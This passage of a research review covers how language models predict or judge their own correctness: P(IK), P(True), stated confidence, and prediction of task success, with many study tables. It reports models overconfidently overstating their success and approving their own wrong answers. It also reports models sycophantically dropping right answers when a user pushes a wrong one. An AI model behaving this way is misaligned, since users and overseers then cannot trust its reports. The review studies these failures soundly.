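| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone generalized to the other tasks to some degree. Calibration generalized less well, and the trivia-trained model gave low scores to almost everything on LAMBADA.

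P(IK) also changed with other text in the prompt, although the training had used no source articles. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. Good hints for maths problems raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, though misleading hints still raised it somewhat.

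These results show that a 2022 model could learn to predict its own success, but not whether a chat model without such training gives useful answers when asked if it will succeed.

### The Feeling of Knowing study

Fu and colleagues measured this directly in November 2026. They had six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family that Alibaba released in 2024, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B judge TriviaQA questions before answering them. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for the sense of knowing something one hasn't yet recalled, but here it refers only to the score J.

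The table gives each model's results before any extra training, and then its AUROC after Fu and colleagues had trained new facts into it.

| Model | Answers right | Says "Yes" when wrong | Says "No" when right | AUROC | AUROC after new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 28% | 85% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 56% | 38% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 8% | 68% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
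| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 51% | 20% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 50% | 19% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 62% | 8% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 81% | 16% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

The two smallest models were near chance and the largest reached 0.819. Size doesn't explain all the differences, since LLaMA answered the most questions correctly but ranked them worse than every Qwen model from 3B up. In a separate test, two older LLaMA-2 models stayed at chance even after training on correct yes-or-no labels.

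The written replies are less useful than the AUROCs suggest. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest AUROC, but it replied "Yes" to 62% of the questions it got wrong. The 3B model replied "No" to 68% of the questions it got right.

It is unclear whether the improvement with size continues. The d′ values that Park and colleagues reported for GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on TriviaQA correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.75, 0.75 and 0.68, if the bell-curve assumptions hold. None is higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. The comparison is loose, partly because frontier models miss so few trivia questions that the remaining errors may be unusually hard to predict. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) also found that larger models were not consistently better at predicting features of their own output, such as whether a question would be difficult for them.

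Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may work less well than reading J. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports tests of ten models on five sets of factual multiple-choice questions. Before training, the confidence that models stated before answering was "essentially uncorrelated with true accuracy", and fine-tuning improved it substantially for all ten. These results may differ from Fu and colleagues' partly because written numbers are coarser than token probabilities and because multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses.

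#### After new facts

Training on new question-answer pairs raised accuracy in all seven models, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but AUROC fell in six of them. The 3B model's AUROC fell almost to chance. The other five fell by 0.016 to 0.042. If this experiment used 1,000 test questions, as the paper's main experiments did, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.02, so none of these smaller falls is convincing on its own.

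However, the pattern recurred in a second run with the Qwen models, where AUROC fell in five of six and the 7B model went from 0.735 to 0.592. Using a different method to edit 200 facts directly into a model's weights also lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.726 to 0.709. The direction of the effect is therefore probably real, but its size varies a lot between runs.

Fu and colleagues reversed the damage by training the updated models on yes-or-no labels, which raised AUROC above its original level in all seven. A developer who adds knowledge to a model should therefore test its self-assessment again, and may have to retrain it.

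#### Where the judgement forms

To find where in the network the judgement arises, Fu and colleagues corrupted the words that named a question's subject. They restored the original internal activations one layer at a time and checked which restorations brought back the model's initial yes-or-no judgement. In the 28-layer 7B model, restoring layer 20 or 21 had the largest effect for all six prompt wordings they tried. Earlier research had placed the recall of facts around a third of the way through the network.

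This order makes sense if the judgement draws on what the model has already begun to recall. But in the 14B model, the late signal appeared for both right and wrong judgements. It probably marks where the model forms its reply, which may or may not be where any accurate information about its knowledge lies.

#### Reasoning before judging

Fu and colleagues also had the 7B model write out solutions to competition maths problems and asked at successive points whether it could solve the problem correctly. J moved towards 0 or 1 as the solution got longer. In this first test, they checked how well J predicted the model's own final "Yes" or "No", so the result shows only that the model became more decided.

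A second test did measure correctness, on 440 problems, using a version of the model trained to judge itself. AUROC rose only modestly, from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.67 with half of the solution visible, but reached 0.91 with all of it. In that last case the model was judging a finished answer, so 0.91 measures self-assessment after answering.

### Predicting success on whole tasks

The same question arises before a model writes or repairs software, where failure can do more harm than a wrong trivia answer. Barkan and colleagues gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for the percentage chance that it would succeed in one attempt, told it not to solve the task, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates.

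Barkan and colleagues found that every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted where they would succeed better than chance, as measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at distinguishing their future successes from failures, but the study found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

They then offered each model a series of nine contracts, which paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for a wrong one. The model saw the results of earlier contracts before deciding on the next. It could solve half of the tasks, so if H is the share of solvable tasks it accepted and F is the share of unsolvable ones:

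expected profit per contract = ½ (H − F)

Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them. Its profits rose because it had become more selective, although its AUROC showed no improvement in distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. The models' decisions were mostly reasonable given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high.

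Tests in 2026 used longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models read a software repository, without running or changing anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would fix a given problem. On 100 tasks, the AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals for the first two reached down to about 0.5. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%.

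In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested newer models in October on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model saw only the task description. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, all three lowered their estimates, but not enough, and the overestimates grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

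GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark, and the small models had scores of 0.30 to 0.40. All three would have scored better if each had ignored the task description and stated its own average success rate for every task, provided it knew that rate. GLM-5.2 would then have scored about 0.20 and the small models about 0.25.

### Is it only a judgement of difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues raised an objection to their own work that applies to nearly all of these results. A model might be estimating how hard a question is for everyone, or how much people have written about the subject. Models train on much the same text, and many of the same questions are hard for them, so such an estimate could give a good AUROC without reflecting anything specific to the model.

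Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment can't rule out that models judge only how hard a task is in general. The series consisted of tasks that all of the original models had solved and tasks that none had, so a perfect judge of general difficulty would have earned the maximum profit. One of Suvarna and colleagues' examples shows how this shortcut can fail. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on the same task, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

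There is also direct evidence that familiarity matters. Fu and colleagues put short texts in front of 1,460 questions and recorded the scores of their specially trained 7B model:

| Text before the question | Average J | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Related sentences, true | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, false | 0.772 | 39.7% |

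Unrelated words made J fall sharply but hardly changed accuracy, and false sentences on the right topic produced the highest score. The question about Curie's dentist can easily lead to this kind of error. Fu and colleagues didn't run the same test on the untrained model, which may behave differently.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to measure how well models judge their own knowledge after accounting for question difficulty. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate whose record it has seen. He compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling statistically for cues such as topic, question length and human difficulty ratings. Where he had token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

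Many models still kept more of the questions they could answer, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the remaining correlation between correctness and the choice to keep a question was never above 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Replacing correctness with the model's earlier uncertainty over the answer options raised the maximum to nearly 0.5. The difficulty cues often predicted the choices at least as well, and some of them misled the models. For example, several models handed over more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on those.

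Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 2022, using two models with the same design but different training text. Among questions that only one of the two could answer, each model's P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the ones it could answer itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares yes-or-no predictions across models on six datasets and reaches a more sceptical conclusion.

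Most of the signal probably comes from how difficult and familiar the question is, with a small part specific to the model. Even so, a crude cue can help a program that uses the prediction to decide when to search the web, because models tend to know more about popular subjects. The cue is least reliable for obscure facts about famous people and for models whose abilities differ from the norm, such as a small model given a task that larger ones do easily.

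## Asking after the answer

In posterior self-assessment, a model judges an answer it has already given. The usual test, as in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), has two steps. First, the model answers a question with no mention of confidence. Then it receives a new prompt containing the question and its answer, and states how confident it is that the answer is correct.

Seeing the answer can help, because some mistakes are easier to recognise than to predict. Suppose a model writes that the John F. Kennedy Memorial Bridge in Louisville opened in 1910. The question gave no sign that the model would make an error, but Kennedy was born in 1917, so the date can't be right.

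Asking after the answer also changes the question from one about the model ("Do you know the capital of Australia?") to one about Australia ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"). Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether an answer is valid is an external fact, even when the model proposed it. So asking afterwards probably won't expose a false belief, and the model may also agree with the answer simply because it is already there.

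### P(True), a method from 2022

The best-known form of posterior self-assessment is P(True), from the same 2022 paper as P(IK). It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, gives the answer as the "Proposed Answer", and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
3. The researchers read off the probability that the model's next choice is "(A)". This is P(True).

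Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths problems and short programs. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and this gap grew with model size.

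The models seemed worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. One likely reason is that a model seldom gives an answer it can easily recognize as wrong, so the mistakes it has to judge are plausible ones. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

Showing the model several of its own answers improved the results. One example prompt contains the question of who was the third president of the United States, five "brainstormed ideas" (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington), and the question of whether James Monroe is correct. The list gives the model alternatives to compare and some indication of how much its samples agree, since Jefferson appears twice. The gain was clear on tasks with short answers and smaller for maths solutions and programs,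 perhaps because two long solutions rarely match closely enough to compare easily. The method also takes more computation, because the model has to answer each question five times.

These results are old, and the main experiments used pretrained models that had not been turned into chat models. Kadavath and colleagues warned that the methods might work less well after training on human preferences. Consistent with that warning, the 13B Llama2-Chat model in Chen and colleagues' comparison replied "Sure" to nearly everything.

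P(True) can still work well in newer chat models, though. On trivia answers from Qwen2.5-7B, Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.85 for P(True), compared with only 0.56 for the confidence the model stated for the same answers. Researchers still use the method on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026).

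### Whether a model favours its own answers

The 2022 models had no explicit signal to distinguish text they had written from text supplied by someone else. In chat models, hidden markers separate the user's messages from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses these markers to test whether a model assigns higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be the model's own.

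They placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, in turn, in either the model's message or the user's, and kept everything else the same. Across six open models, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The difference varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B.

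The researchers chose the answers, and three in four were wrong, so the model often showed extra confidence in something it would not have written. The extra confidence depended on where the answer appeared in the conversation. This suggests presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, which is easy to do and improved calibration. But these models were overconfident, so lowering their confidence in every answer would also tend to improve calibration. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

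Visible reasoning can have a similar effect. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that showing a model the reasoning behind an answer changed how often it approved the answer, and could mislead it. This happened in much the same way whether the model had just written the answer or was acting as a separate judge. In this case, seeing a persuasive argument seems to matter more than having written the answer.

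### One model with two opposite leans

Ren and colleagues asked the same models to assess themselves before and after answering, though their prior prompt is, strictly speaking, an abstention prompt. For the posterior prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to reply "True" or "False", or "Unknown" if it couldn't judge. The table gives results for 500 questions from Natural Questions. The models are old; the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 date from January 2024.

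| Model | Answers right | Gave up beforehand | Called its answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 27.2% | 29.2% | 72.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 33.4% | 57.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 15.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 16.6% | 6.6% | 58.4% |

ChatGPT gave up on 287 of 500 questions, but when a different prompt required it to answer every question, it called 422 of its answers right. It must therefore have approved its answers to at least 209 of the questions it had given up on, or about 73% of them. The model might seem cautious or overconfident, depending on which test someone saw.

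GPT-4 tended to claim knowledge both before and after answering. It rarely refused, but it could answer only 9% of the questions it refused, compared with 39% of the rest. ChatGPT refused more often, but its refusals were less informative, since it could answer 26% of the questions it refused and 43% of the rest.

Neither model was good at rejecting its own mistakes. Even if both models approved every right answer, ChatGPT must also have approved at least 77% of its wrong ones, and GPT-4 at least 85%. These minimums are somewhat too high because Ren and colleagues graded by exact match, which marks some correct answers wrong.

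In a further test, unrelated passages changed GPT-4's judgments of its own knowledge far more than its accuracy. Ren and colleagues gave it ten unrelated Wikipedia passages with each question and told it that it could use its own knowledge instead. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 34.4%, but it gave up on 71.4% of the questions, up from 15.2%, and approved 54.0% of its answers, down from 90.2%.

### Why the two judgements have different targets

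A model's confidence before and after answering can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, the best estimate of its chance of being right is 60%, but afterwards the estimate should be high if the answer is right and low if it is wrong.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, built a training method on this distinction. The model states a confidence, reasons, answers, and then states a second confidence. During training it attempts each problem N times. Let c_i be 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the share of the N attempts that are right. The reward for attempt i is:

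R_i = c_i + format_i + [1 − (before_i − s)²] + [1 − (after_i − c_i)²]

"Format" is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The third term pulls the earlier confidence towards the success rate on the problem, and the last term pulls the later confidence towards the result of the particular attempt.

The argument is stronger for the later confidence than for the earlier one. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets six right. If we train the earlier confidence on the single results, six 1s and four 0s, the value with the smallest average squared error is still 60%, so the target is noisy but not wrong. Training the later confidence on the success rate is worse, because the model then scores best by stating 60% after every attempt, including the four that failed.

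Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on maths problems with numerical answers. The table gives ECE and AUROC for two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Where a method produces two confidences, the scores are for the later one.

| Training | 7B: ECE / AUROC | 30B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None for calibration | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.137 / 0.609 |
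| Rewards for right answers only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.162 / 0.528 |
| Confidence before, target s | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.023 / 0.508 |
| Confidence after, target s | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.787 |
| Confidence after, target c | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 |
| Confidence after, mix of s and c | 0.059 / 0.780 | 0.027 / 0.811 |
| Both, with the targets swapped | 0.024 / 0.790 | 0.087 / 0.739 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.022 / 0.797 |

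In the 7B model, CALIBER was clearly better calibrated than the single-confidence methods and had the highest AUROC. In the 30B model, it was only marginally better calibrated than some of them, and its AUROC was slightly below the best. Finlay and colleagues used these test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so all the trained models' scores may be slightly too high.

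The comparison with swapped targets is the most direct test of the argument, and its results on these problems were mixed. Swapping clearly harmed the 30B model but slightly improved the 7B model's ECE. The evidence is stronger on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. On TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version at both model sizes. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.111 with CALIBER and 0.256 with swapped targets.

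A model trained on the "wrong" target, the problem's overall success rate, still reached an AUROC of 0.79 when it stated its confidence after answering. On TriviaQA it ranked its answers slightly better than CALIBER did, at both sizes. Much of what a model reports after answering may therefore still be an estimate of how hard the question is. In the 7B model, CALIBER's confidence on the new kinds of question rose by only 5 percentage points on average after a right answer and fell by 4 after a wrong one.

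### How much seeing the answer helps

Asking for confidence after the answer seems to help models without special training, but usually only a little. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after they answered, using 1,800 questions in each of three areas. Before answering, the average AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the area and the group of models. Asking afterwards gave better results in nearly every case, and it helped most in maths. This makes sense, since working through a calculation can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question, while recalling a name produces little new evidence. One exception was logic problems, where the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave beforehand was better at separating right answers from wrong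 ones.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 100 hard problems, some involving code or images. Before solving each problem, the model gave a "gut-feeling score" from 0 to 1, with instructions not to calculate. After answering, it scored its answer and gave a reason. For each model, Cao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from the two scores whether the answer was right. The middle columns below show AUROC. The study graded 0.60 or more as a pass and less than 0.55 as a fail. A few entries give only the range implied by the grade.

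| Model | Before | After | Combined | ECE of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 or more | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.754 | 0.171 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.60 or more | 0.60 or more | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.834 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.518 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.835 | 0.408 |
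| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.455 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.481 |

The later score ranked answers better in six of the eight models that can be compared, and worse in Gemini 3 Flash and Trinity. But with 100 problems, a typical AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Trinity solved only four problems, so its figures are close to meaningless.

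Combining the scores beat the better single score by 0.02 to 0.04 in five of the seven models with complete figures. This small gain may be inflated, because Cao and colleagues tried 134 versions of the classifier for each model and kept the one with the highest AUROC on these same problems. They did, however, score each version on problems held out from its training.

Calibration was a bigger problem than ranking. Seven of the nine models had an ECE of about 0.3 or more after answering. The classifier, trained on graded examples, corrected most of this miscalibration.

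### Using the scores to decide when to try again

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones is useful if a system can use it to decide where to spend more effort. Cao and colleagues found that no model consistently did this on its own by reasoning for longer on problems where its confidence was low. They therefore built a system to direct effort this way for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model whose scores passed all their tests of ranking and calibration.

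The model gives its first score, solves the problem and gives its second score. If the classifier judges the answer likely enough to be right, the system stops. Otherwise the model tries again with a different method, up to four attempts. The prompt for each new attempt includes the earlier answers and the reasons for the model's doubts, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model picks one without access to the scores.

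On 1,859 problems from three benchmarks, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The selective system made 2.4 attempts per problem on average, and the cost per problem rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and then having a model choose among them was less accurate, at 53.7%, and cost more, at $1.42.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from self-assessment. In a smaller test with 100 problems, a single attempt got 44.0% right and the full system got 47.0%. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7%. Removing the earlier score from the full system gave 45.0%, and removing the later one gave 42.0%. The full system scored highest, as one would hope, but its 95% interval ran from 37% to 57%, so the test is too small to show how much self-assessment helped.

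The model's confidence in its first answer predicted where accuracy would improve. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where confidence was low, and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where it was high.

Picking the highest-scoring of several attempts at a problem did no better than making a single attempt. The scores varied about 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem. This again suggests that the later score mostly reflects the problem and only partly the answer the model is judging.

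### "Are you sure?" and yielding to the user

In everyday use, people ask "Are you sure?" far more often than they ask for a probability, and the model often replies with a new answer instead of judging the old one. *Certainty robustness* (2026) lists four possible outcomes: the model keeps a right answer, abandons a right answer, corrects a wrong answer or repeats a wrong answer.

If a model changes its answer when asked about it, that is not clear evidence that it doubted the first one. It may have found a mistake, or it may have treated the question as a sign that the user disagrees. Chat models tend to adopt views that users express, which is called sycophancy. A model may also repeat a wrong answer despite having low confidence in it, because it has no better one.

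Tran separated these possibilities by changing only the user's second message. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received one of several follow-ups.

| User's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
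| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Asking again changed almost nothing. After the bare challenge, the closest to a sceptical "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. A model that reliably spotted its mistakes when it reconsidered would keep most of its right answers and correct most of its wrong ones.

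The answers mostly followed whatever the user supplied, whether it was right or wrong. Telling the model that it was wrong added little to stating the correct answer, and stating a wrong answer plainly did more damage than stating it as part of a challenge. (Most of the right answers "lost" after the user challenged the model with the correct answer were grading errors.)

The same contrast appeared in other open models and question sets. In each group of 200 questions that Tran reports in detail, a challenge that included the correct answer corrected between 48 and 116 answers, while asking again corrected at most 11. Models differed more in how well they resisted a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B lost 56 right answers when challenged with a wrong one, while Phi-4 lost only 8. Tran tested mostly small open models, and larger commercial ones may resist better.

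Tests of sycophancy can also fail to separate these effects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which the user either suggests an answer along with the question or challenges the model after it has answered, without suggesting an alternative. A difference in results between the two could come from the timing or from the suggested answer, so the paper adds a later challenge that names an answer.

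Tran also followed the 81 answers that were still wrong after the first request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn of the conversation, corrected two of them. Starting a new chat corrected none, as expected, since the model always picked its most probable token and so should answer the same question in the same way. The model did signal more doubt about these persistent errors when Tran allowed it to abstain. It abstained on 94% of them, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed right.

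Tran's measurements of P(True) before and after the follow-up most clearly separate self-assessment from yielding. Asking again or agreeing changed P(True) by less than 0.01 on average. When a challenge with a wrong answer led the model to give up a right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Across all the answers after the challenge, P(True) still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.86, about the same as before. When the model gave up a right answer, it often seems to have repeated the user's wrong answer while still rating it as probably false.

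## Confidence stated as a number or a phrase

Verbalised confidence, such as "Canberra, 95%" or "Canberra, almost certain", is meant to distinguish a good guess from a near-certainty, which "Sure" or "Unsure" doesn't do. To be useful, it has to work as the probability that the answer is right, and a few other things are easy to mistake for that probability.

Tone does not count as stated confidence, even when a model gives a wrong date in a firm, fluent sentence. A hedge such as "I may be mistaken" comes closer, but it doesn't show how confident the model is, and a hedge added to every reply doesn't help the reader judge any particular one.

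The probability of being right also differs from the spread of answers the model might give. If a model is asked for any prime number below 208 and picks at random among the 46 that exist, it will give each one only about 2% of the time, but every answer will be right, so the correct confidence is 100%. A model with a false belief, on the other hand, may give the same wrong answer every time. Stated numbers don't reliably track the spread either. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) recounts an example from earlier work in which a model gave one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

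### From trained to prompted confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differ greatly from people's, so it couldn't do well by imitating how confident people sound. For each type of question, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that percentage as the confidence label for 100 of its answers. The labels therefore described the type of question, not the particular answer. One correct answer, which rounded 57,368 to 57,400, was labeled 19% because GPT-3 usually got roundings of that type wrong.

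The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction, and the tests used other kinds. What GPT-3 learned carried over to some of the new questions but not all. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than token probability (0.37) and a constant confidence chosen to fit the training questions (0.34). On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant and worse than token probability (0.104).

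The choice of words hardly mattered. Lin and colleagues got very slightly better results with the labels "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" than with five labels ranging from "lowest" to "highest". The model learns what each label means from the accuracy paired with it in the training examples.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed that chat models could state fairly well-calibrated confidence without such training. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on trivia, science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4's stated confidence on trivia had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the model's own probabilities.

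Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities for most of the models trained on human preferences, so they estimated them from ten sampled answers. For those models, they were comparing stated confidence with sampling agreement, though people often cite the study as evidence that stated numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities. Better calibration also didn't guarantee better ranking, since sampling agreement ranked trivia answers clearly better than stated confidence did for Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat.

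Later in 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared prompts, sampling methods and ways of combining several answers. They found that models often stated too much confidence, but more capable models tended to be better calibrated, according to the summary in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### What the form of the prompt changes

In their basic prompt, Tian and colleagues asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. They also tried asking for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and requesting the probability in a second message. In another version, the model explained its reasoning before it guessed. In the last version, it chose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

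The table gives their results for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The first number in each cell is the ECE. The second, which measures ranking, is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, so higher is better. The paper describes its ECE as using squared gaps, so these values may not be comparable with those from other studies.

| Prompt or signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
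|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.140 / 0.869 | 0.256 / 0.752 | 0.451 / 0.418 |
| One guess | 0.068 / 0.879 | 0.234 / 0.744 | 0.389 / 0.545 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 / 0.894 | 0.132 / 0.766 | 0.361 / 0.485 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 / 0.896 | 0.065 / 0.763 | 0.203 / 0.455 |
| One guess, probability in a second message | 0.131 / 0.855 | 0.340 / 0.677 | 0.431 / 0.483 |
| Reasoning and guess, probability in a second message | 0.110 / 0.830 | 0.323 / 0.683 | 0.419 / 0.551 |
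| Phrase, with the probability people give it | 0.062 / 0.884 | 0.166 / 0.703 | 0.306 / 0.503 |
| Phrase, with its measured accuracy | 0.058 / 0.878 | 0.064 / 0.674 | 0.125 / 0.492 |

Asking for four guesses greatly improved calibration on the two harder sets, but it hardly changed the ranking on SciQ and made it worse on TruthfulQA. The idea comes from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong.

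Tian and colleagues also rescaled the confidences by raising each one to a power fitted to graded answers. On SciQ, this cut the ECE to 0.084 for one guess and 0.051 for four. Listing alternatives therefore seems mainly to lower inflated confidences, and anyone with some graded answers can make most of that correction by rescaling afterwards.

Asking for the probability in a second message made calibration worse on all three sets. With this two-message prompt, having the model reason first made little difference. Newer models trained to reason at length give different results, as discussed below.

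In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate each completed task from 1 to 10 for confidence and six other qualities, including the effort it took and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Each model's best rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence, on average, but this overstates the benefit because one can only pick the best rating after seeing the results. Effort also added information when combined with confidence, and on its own it predicted failure about as well as confidence from more elaborate prompts, such as those asking for reasoning or four guesses.

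### Phrases compared with numbers

When a model states its confidence as a phrase such as "likely", someone has to decide what probability the phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues used the probabilities that 123 people had assigned to such phrases in a survey and, as a second method, the model's measured accuracy when it chose each phrase.

With the survey values, GPT-4's phrases were worse calibrated than its numbers on trivia (an ECE of 0.051 versus 0.024), but better on SciQ (0.148 versus 0.201) and TruthfulQA (0.241 versus 0.350). The ranking scores for phrases and numbers were within 0.03 of each other on every set. Converting phrases with measured accuracy gave much lower ECEs on the harder sets, but comparing these with the ECEs for raw numbers isn't fair because the conversion uses graded answers.

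In one of the few newer studies, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how confident it was in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE was 0.51 for percentages and 0.44 for phrases, both far worse than the 0.23 for P(True). Confidence stated as a phrase also depended more on whether the answer appeared in the model's own message, as described earlier. Neither format has a consistent advantage, though numbers save the reader from interpreting a phrase.

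### A few round numbers

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly use only a few values. Dai and Wang gave six models 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. The prompt defined 0 as no confidence and 100 as absolute certainty. The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's replies.

| Model | Commonest value | Share of replies | Three commonest values | Different values used | Right overall | Right at commonest value |
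|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 81% | 85% |
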